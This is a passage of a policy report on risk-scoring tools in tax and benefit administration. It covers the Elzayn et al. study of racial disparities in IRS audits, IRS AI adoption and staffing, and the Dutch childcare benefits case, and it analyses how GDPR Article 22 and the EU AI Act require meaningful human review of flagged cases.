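*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of who gets audited. The team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. They also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014.

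The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method amounts to multiplying odds:

odds that a taxpayer is Black = odds in the whole population × *f* × *s* × *g*

Here *f* is how many times as common the taxpayer's first name is among Black people as among everyone else, and *s* and *g* are the same ratios for the surname and the neighbourhood. If 12 per cent of the population is Black, the starting odds are 12 to 88. If *f* is 2, *s* is 3 and *g* is 4, the odds become 288 to 88, a 77 per cent probability that the taxpayer is Black.

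The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore tested it on about 2.5 million taxpayers they could match to voter records in North Carolina, where many voters state their race. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they counted the taxpayer in the example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This makes the groups look more alike than they are, so it understates the gap. Second, they fitted a straight line to the audit rates at each probability and compared its two ends. This overstates the gap because, even among people of the same race, those the formula rated as more likely to be Black were audited more often. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

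The first method gives an audit rate of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. The second gives a ratio of 4.7. The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependents who claimed the credit. In that group, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

Black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people, but this explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Among claimants alone, the lower estimates of the audit rate were 3.00 per cent for Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent for others. In the researchers' main calculation, unequal audit rates among claimants account for 70 to 73 per cent of the total gap, though other methods give shares from 32 to 83 per cent.

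The disparity could arise without anyone at the IRS treating Black claimants differently. Computers select most of these returns and do not use race. Elzayn and colleagues examined what the system was designed to find, using the random audits to simulate several ways of choosing the same share of claimants, 1.45 per cent.

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
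|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows with true amounts describe a perfect selection, which no agency could achieve because it would have to know audit results in advance. They separate the effect of the choice of target from the effect of prediction errors. If the IRS audited the returns with the largest underpayments of any kind, it would audit Black claimants less often than others.

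This is because the two targets catch different mistakes. The biggest underpayments come from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they seem poor enough for the credit. The biggest overclaims of credits mostly involve children who do not meet the rules. By the lower estimates, such errors appeared on 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. Some of these errors probably result from how the rules are written. If an unmarried couple raise the woman's child together on the man's earnings, he generally cannot claim the credit for that child, but a married couple could.

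Targeting overclaimed credits makes audits cheaper because few of the claimants selected have substantial business income. Auditing a claimant with such income cost the IRS about $370, against $23 for other claimants. If the agency targeted underpaid tax instead, the share of audits involving these business claimants would rise from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost would rise from roughly $33 to $345. In the simulations, however, the average underpaid tax found per audit also rose, from $5,952 to $10,164. The IRS would need to collect only a fraction of the extra $4,200 to cover the extra $312 in costs. It would probably have to do fewer audits at first, because examiners who understand business accounts are scarce.

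Errors in prediction seem to widen the gap further. The actual difference between the two groups was 1.96 percentage points, but perfect detection of overclaimed credits would have produced a difference of only 1.08 points. Incomplete records may contribute to these errors. Birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack the father's name, so a father with a valid claim could appear unrelated to the child.

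The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not publish the real selection formula, so the evidence about the choice of target comes from imitations. The imitation designed to find overclaimed credits selected people in nearly the same proportions as the IRS did, which makes it a credible stand-in. The study covers whom the IRS selected, not what examiners did next. Like the Dutch figures on nationality, it describes an inequality that would remain even if every examiner were fair.

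### What checks an examiner

When a claimant replies, an examiner judges the documents. If they are insufficient and an audit report has gone out, the IRS manual requires employees to telephone the taxpayer or their representative. The IRS described this rule in a reply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the agency that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress on the agency's failings. A call could clear up a simple mistake, such as sending the wrong school letter, in minutes. Dutch handlers had no general duty to call and seldom did. But the rule is not evidence of how often IRS employees call, and it does not cover claimants who send nothing.

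Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the examiner's immediate supervisor must approve a penalty in writing, unless it is "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied this exception to a penalty that a computer program had determined without human review. The safeguard therefore covers penalties from an examiner who has studied the file but not those that nobody has reviewed, which is the reverse of what one might expect. Congress may have thought that simple arithmetic needs no approval. That is sensible for a late-filing charge, but less so when a program has also determined that the underlying claim is false.

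The IRS can also ban people from the earned income tax credit, for two years if they recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules and for ten if they committed fraud. A parent entitled to $5,000 a year would lose $10,000 in a two-year ban, which could be more than the original mistake. Like the Dutch label of intent or gross negligence, a ban depends on what the person knew or should have known, and a missing document is poor evidence of that. In her 2013 report to Congress, the National Taxpayer Advocate, Nina Olson, concluded that the IRS had improperly banned many people. That finding is the nearest American parallel to the Dutch label, but it is old, and it concerns how officials judged blame, not whether a risk score influenced them.

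The Taxpayer Advocate has more power than the Dutch National Ombudsman, who could criticise the Benefits Office but not give it orders. If the IRS's handling of a case is causing someone significant hardship, the Advocate can order the agency to release property or stop certain actions against them. But someone still has to ask for help, and a worker who could not understand the first letter may not know the office exists.

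After an ordinary audit, the IRS must send a notice of deficiency before it can impose extra tax. The taxpayer then normally has 90 days to take the case to the Tax Court without paying first. The IRS also has its own appeals office. Dutch parents had weaker protection, since they usually had to wait months for the Dutch benefits office to decide on an objection before they could go to court. The right to sue before paying helps less when the IRS is already holding a taxpayer's refund, because the taxpayer goes without the money during the dispute.

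Every one of these protections depends on the taxpayer responding or on an employee making a decision, so they largely fail to cover taxpayers who never reply. In those cases, the software sends the notice of deficiency, and the refusal becomes final when the 90 days pass. The IRS has a procedure for reconsidering a closed audit, but the taxpayer has to start it.

### Selection and staffing in 2026

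The IRS is using more AI while employing far fewer people. Its workforce fell from 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to Capitol Technology University's *Audited by an Algorithm* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022. Forty-three of the 126 dealt with tax compliance or fraud, and 18 of those were already in operation.

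In most of these 43 uses, a model produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. People usually mean this arrangement when they speak of keeping a human in the loop. GAO describes how it is meant to work but does not measure how often officials disagree with the model. GAO also found two fraud tools that make a decision without human review, one of which pauses refunds for suspected identity theft. An employee looks at those cases afterwards.

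The agency has also lost many of the staff who are supposed to supervise the models. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its capacity, including contractors, and the research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI. Officials warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training and correcting the models. One said the agency might not introduce a model for prioritising returns because there might be nobody to do the audits. A new policy in February 2026 brought back expert review of AI uses that seriously affect people's rights, but GAO found no plan for replacing the missing skills.

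In 2024 the IRS replaced the scoring model in the Dependent Database with a machine-learning model. In a pilot, the new model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. Many of the returns it selected ended as default audits, so the lower rate may partly reflect the selection of people who would not reply or whose documents would fall short. The agency was also testing a separate model for choosing other individual returns. That model was expected to bring in more money per hour of work but also to lead to more audits of people who had done nothing wrong. When TIGTA reported in 2025, managers had not decided whether to use it.

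In 2024 the IRS agreed to calculate the no-change rate with and without unanswered audits, and to check its scores and outside records for reliability and bias. GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open in mid-2026, but the latest IRS updates were from January 2025, so the agency may have done some of the work since then.

Human classification has not disappeared completely, as instructions that the IRS (2026) put into effect in January still cover it, including for returns connected with criminal restitution. Money cites an agency document listing more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for finding valuable cases. The IRS paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million for a contract under which three case-selection models were tested, but it is unclear whether the work will continue.

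### The two agencies compared

| | Dutch childcare benefit | US tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used to build the score | Cases that officials had checked or suspected | Random audits for the discriminant function score, past audits for the credit score used until 2024 |
| Who could reject a selection | The case handler | A classifier and later the examiner for discriminant scores, but usually nobody before the first letter for credit claims |
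| What the official knew | That the model had picked the file, but not why | The three most suspicious items, on individual returns with high discriminant scores |
| No reply | A handler often stopped the benefit | Software can refuse the credit |
| Small gap in the evidence | Could cost the whole year's benefit | The IRS generally refuses the item in question |
| Blame | A label that barred a personal payment plan | A ban from the credit for two years, or ten for fraud |
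| Measure of success | Money saved, with a yearly target | No-change rate and money protected or recovered |
| Court | Upheld full repayment until 2019 | Tax Court can hear the case before payment |

The largest practical difference is how much an error could cost. Someone who wrongly loses a $2,000 tax credit for one year is in trouble, but the all-or-nothing rule could cost a Dutch parent many times that. American examiners could be just as deferential as Dutch handlers and still do less damage, so the absence of a comparable scandal in the United States is not evidence that they question their cases more.

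There is little direct evidence on whether IRS examiners question the selection. The IRS has published nothing comparable to the Dutch study of 2,400 old files, limited as that was. The available figures do not show how often examiners drop issues a model recommends, whether they accept weaker proof from taxpayers whom a computer did not select, or how often the Tax Court overturns their decisions on flagged credit claims. Interviews with examiners about what a high score means to them would also help, since these reports include no US testimony like the Dutch accounts of handlers searching for something to confirm the score.

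Examiners in the random audits work on returns that nobody suspected, but they go through them almost line by line for research, while an ordinary audit of a credit claim covers one or two issues by post. Any difference in the results could come from the method, so the random audits don't provide the comparison that the Dutch study lacked. A fairer test would mix randomly chosen claims into the ordinary process without telling the examiners. The Benefits Office could also have run this test.

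## What does the law require of an official who reviews a flagged case, and is it met today?

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It protects people against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. Article 22 does not apply if an official genuinely makes the decision.

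The ban on fully automated decisions has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies can normally rely only on the last. Dutch law contains a general authorisation, but it excludes decisions based on profiling. A Dutch agency may therefore let a computer approve a tax return exactly as the taxpayer filed it, if the safeguards are good enough, but may not let it refuse someone a benefit because of their profile.

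The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit rating company, which would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had no remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

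### Did Article 22 cover the risk classification model?

A case handler at the Benefits Office always made the final decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling this is not decisive, because the bank's employees in that case also had the last word. The test is how strongly the handlers drew on the score.

The score probably did not influence the final decision strongly enough to meet the legal threshold. Most handlers never saw it, and they left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37 per cent of the childcare cases that the model selected, so the share that ended in a cut was far from "almost all". When a handler cut a benefit because the invoices showed fewer hours than the parent had claimed, the decision rested on the invoices.

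The withheld payments are a stronger case. Marta, the new applicant in the earlier example, would have been €2,700 short after a three-month check, even if the handler then approved her claim in full. Experienced staff looked over the selected applications on the day of each run, but they were approving the model, and nobody had yet contacted the parents. If that was not a real review of Marta's application, her payments were withheld solely because of her position on the list. The decision to withhold them would then have been automated and based on profiling, for which Dutch law has no exception. A careful review of her bank statements later would not have made that decision lawful.

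The office could reasonably reply that waiting for a check is an ordinary inconvenience for a parent who kept receiving the benefit at the old amount. That reply is much less convincing for a new applicant with a daycare bill to pay.

Article 22 covers only the last year and a half of the model's use. The EU directive that preceded the GDPR contained a similar but narrower ban, so the earlier years were also regulated. The SCHUFA ruling came four years after the office had stopped using the model, but the court was interpreting a text that had applied since 2018.

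### When being selected is itself a harm

On 10 October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised the state secretary for taxation on how Article 22 applies to tools that select tax returns for manual checks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation it later sent to the tax administration, summarises the advice. Without a specific law, an agency may use automated risk selection only if:

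- it has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it;
- it checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
- significant effects follow only after meaningful human intervention;
- selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
- people can find out enough about the selection.

The authority does not regard every check as a significant effect. Extra effort, some delay, a light routine check and a higher chance that an official will discover a mistake normally fall below the threshold. This is sensible, because otherwise hardly any agency could choose whom to check.

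Selection becomes more serious when its effects last, recur or spread. The authority gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and large deductions for care costs, whom a combination of rules might select year after year. In a case the Amsterdam court of appeal decided in 2023, a computer had selected a taxpayer's return partly because officials had corrected an earlier one.

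Such a rule can quickly make checks almost permanent, which places a person under constant suspicion even if each check is light. Suppose an ordinary taxpayer has a 2 per cent chance of a check each year, and someone with an earlier correction has a 50 per cent chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one check is about 10 per cent for the ordinary taxpayer (1 − 0.98⁵) and 97 per cent for the other (1 − 0.5⁵).

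The authority is also wary of agencies that keep or share the profiles of people a tool has marked as a risk. If this happens automatically and the profiles are used in other decisions, it will readily count as a significant effect and fall under the ban. The Benefits Office reused risk scores in reports on possible organised fraud. Staff added those scores themselves, so the reuse may not have been automatic in the legal sense, but it carried the risk that this condition is meant to prevent.

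The advice also covers simple rules. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an agency that selects large amounts because it assumes they carry more risk is profiling, and it needs statistical evidence for that assumption. The High Benefit, High Risk rule was based on such an assumption. A rule that compares a return with data from an employer or a bank is much easier to justify, because it selects cases by contradictions in the facts instead of by type of person.

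### Four conditions for a meaningful review

Under the authority's standard, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. A symbolic role is not enough. The authority's explanation can be summarized as four conditions, which the procedure used from 2013 to 2019 only partly met.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Benefits Office, 2013 to 2019 |
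|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant facts, including what the person concerned could add | Handlers did not know why the model had picked a file, and often stopped a benefit after one unanswered letter |
| Authority | Power to change the outcome and to weigh individual circumstances | Handlers could clear a file, but the all-or-nothing rule left no room to weigh a small gap |
| Time | Freedom from pressure that hampers judgement | Probably enough on average |
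| Competence | Training, and a rough understanding of how the tool reaches its result | Handlers received no explanation of the selection, and many staff at the office were temporary |

Lack of time probably doesn't explain why so few handlers telephoned parents, although the office as a whole was badly stretched. The extra teams that mainly handled the model's selections had about 100 full-time posts, and the model produced roughly 15,500 checks a year. That is 155 checks per post, or almost a day and a half for each check. The actual time per check was lower, because the teams had other work and the posts may have included managers. But even with half a day per file, a handler could have telephoned the parent.

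The authority also expects reviewers to go against the algorithm where necessary and not to accept its output too readily. This part of the standard most directly concerns automation bias, and the file study suggests that the handlers did fairly well on it. Their review was weakest where they lacked facts or could not act on them.

Article 22 is poorly suited to challenging the all-or-nothing rule, even though that rule denied handlers the authority to decide otherwise. If a handler had to take away a year's benefit over a missing receipt, the rule determined the consequence, not the computer. Similarly, a judge's decision does not become automated because the penalty is mandatory. A parent who lost benefits this way needed the principle that government decisions must be proportionate, which the highest administrative court did not apply until October 2019.

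The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens rejects the reading of the law that an agency may profile people as long as a person looks at the case after the decision is made. The office's 2011 plan to act first and hear objections later would not meet this standard if the first decision were automated.

### What a signature can hide

Requiring a human reviewer can also protect a bad selection system. Article 22 forbids decisions based on profiling that have significant effects, but it no longer applies if an official's intervention is meaningful. An agency that wants to keep its model therefore has a strong reason to put an official's name under each decision and to overstate that official's role.

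Suppose two handlers each receive 100 flagged applications, 70 of which are correct. Karim rings every parent who has not replied and cuts only the 30 benefits that are too high. Wim spends two minutes on each file and cuts all 100. In both cases the records show that an official reviewed the application and made the decision. A parent who complains that a computer treated her as a risk will hear that Wim decided. If the decisions later prove wrong, Wim will also be the easiest person to blame, although his managers may have allowed him only two minutes per file.

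This is a good objection to treating a signature as proof, but not to human review itself. If the office had cut every childcare benefit that the model flagged, parents in the 37 per cent of cases that handlers cleared would also have lost money. The review had serious defects, but it protected these parents from the final cut.

There must be evidence of a reviewer's influence beyond the signature, such as what the official looked up, whom they called and why they departed from the selection. The rate of departures alone is not enough, because Wim and a careful handler whose cases all contained real errors would both have a rate of zero.

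### The tax administration's hundred tools

The tax administration, from which the Benefits Office has since separated, still uses more than 100 tools to select which tax returns and requests an employee will look at again. In March 2025 the data protection authority asked for details of each tool, and the answers showed that the administration had recorded little about them.

| Tools in use in 2025 | Share |
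|---|---|
| Selection criteria based on general experience | 40% |
| Criteria with a scientific or legal basis, according to the administration | Almost 30% |
| Criteria based on statistical analysis | Under 10% |
| Origin of the criteria not recorded | Almost 15% |
| Human intervention, according to the administration | Over 75% |
| No human intervention | Almost 15% |
| Data protection impact assessment carried out | Under 10% |
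| Human rights assessment carried out | None |

The oldest tool dated from 1994 or 1995, and for more than 15 per cent of the tools nobody could say when they were first used. Over a fifth of the tools used characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality. Some of these characteristics are legitimately relevant in tax law, for instance where a deduction has an age limit.

The figures are rough, because departments understood the questions differently. Some described the judgement of a team of experts as general experience, while others called it a scientific or legal basis. The law requires human intervention only where the outcome has a significant effect, so the tools without it are not necessarily unlawful. The "over 75 per cent" figure is the administration's own, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the administration to find out whether the human intervention was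 meaningful.

The authority asked for a plan to test every tool, giving priority to those that posed the greatest risks to people's rights. It recommended comparing each tool's selections with a random sample to see whether the tool picked some groups too often. It also wanted evidence that each tool found more breaches than random checks would. The Benefits Office could not have answered either question about its risk classification model from the surviving records. In February 2026, after receiving the plan, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) said that it would follow the work closely and that the administration had to free up enough experts and staff.

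Testing for discrimination is difficult because an agency cannot compare ethnic groups without data on ethnicity. The authority has since told the finance ministry that the tax administration may use such sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

### The review of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the state secretary for taxation, Eelco Eerenberg, sent parliament the authority's review of the tax administration, which covered 2024 to mid-2026. In his covering letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), he called the review sharp and clear. The authority examined twelve areas and found that the administration fell short in ten, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond*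 (2026). Several of these shortcomings, such as poor records of which employees look at whose data, did not concern risk selection.

Two findings bear on flagged cases. The administration could not show that meaningful human intervention took place, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria. It had not yet checked every tool to see whether a person really intervenes where the law requires it, so nobody knows how many of the reviews are meaningful. The first finding therefore does not show that employees approve whatever the computer selects. The authority allows a computer to approve an ordinary return if the safeguards are sufficient, although Dagblad010 writes that algorithms may never decide without a person.

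The newspaper *Trouw* reported that the administration had so far examined only three of its hundred algorithms. The article is listed in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026). De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Eerenberg laat de Belastingdienst jouw gegevens nog jaren onvoldoende beschermen* (2026), a hostile piece on an opinion site that quotes the letter at length, says that the administration counted only "a small number" by mid-2026. This is consistent with *Trouw*'s figure but does not confirm it.

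The administration replied that it was not satisfied with the results. It said that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years and that it was looking for improvements it could make sooner. It planned to have forty tools tested in 2026 and the rest in 2027. Eerenberg wrote that the tests had so far given no reason to change or stop any of the tools.

That reassurance means little if he based it on only three tests. If 63 of the 100 tools were faulty and the administration picked three at random, all three would still be sound about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Three good results would therefore not rule out faults in more than half of the tools. Forty good results would be much more informative, especially if the administration tested the riskiest tools first.

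The NPD, a network of Dutch public service agencies, accepts that the concerns are legitimate but argues that untested tools are often necessary and that switching them all off would endanger services. This argument is persuasive for a rule that compares a tax return with an employer's figures, but weaker for a tool whose criteria nobody wrote down, because the agency cannot show that such a tool works better than picking returns at random.

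### The Benefits Office's present tools

The review did not cover the Benefits Office, which has its own successors to the risk classification model. For rent benefit, the office chose in 2021 to try out a method that flags a specific oddity, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and shows it to both the handler and the applicant. This largely meets the condition on information, because the handler knows what to ask and the applicant knows what to explain. It does not by itself give the handler authority to overlook a harmless gap, and the office would still need evidence that applicants with frequent rent changes make more mistakes.

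The office uses another model to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. It has used the model since 2022 and was still using it in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them identified by the model. A parent who hears in March that her new salary will lower her benefit can correct the estimate then, instead of facing a debt of a thousand euros or more the following year.

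In May 2025 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reported serious flaws in this model. Colleagues who investigated abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. A parent who told her adviser, expecting help, that she had forgotten to report a partner moving in could therefore give investigators evidence against her. There is no report that this happened, but the 2024 advice warns against this kind of spread from one purpose to another, and a parent who feared it would have good reason to refuse the help. The office had also not entered the model in the public register of government algorithms, so outsiders could not check how it worked.

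An offer of help is unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22, since a parent can decline it. The office therefore doesn't need a human to review the model's output before making the offer. The parent needs protection later, when someone decides what else the office may do with her answers.

### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Those people must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not explicitly require that they have enough time, though one could read "support" to include it.

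Reviewers can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it, and the act sets no limit on how often they may wrongly follow a system. A supplier could comply by providing an on-screen warning and a training course. The requirements on authority and support would have mattered more to the Benefits Office's handlers than the warning.

A system that selects benefit claims for review can count as high-risk under the act. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Rent benefit is fairly clearly covered as housing assistance, and childcare benefit probably qualifies as social security. A system that only does preparatory work can fall outside the category, unless it profiles people. The model for offering parents guidance is harder to classify, because it profiles them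 without deciding on their benefit.

The ordinary selection of tax returns for review is not on the list of high-risk uses. The act treats some law enforcement systems as high-risk, but its preamble says that the administrative work of tax authorities is not in that group. A model that ranked rent benefit applications could therefore be high-risk, but the same model would generally not be if it were applied to tax returns.

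Many tools may fall outside the act, because it does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Only a few of the tax administration's tools used machine learning to set their criteria or weights. Even the old risk classification model's coverage might have been disputed, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition of an AI system. The GDPR, by contrast, applies whether a tool uses a human-written rule about large benefits or a neural network.

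The AI Act's duties for high-risk benefit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they change the design significantly before then. A benefits agency that introduces a selection model in 2026 may therefore run it for almost four years before the act's rules on human oversight apply. Until then, its applicants depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.
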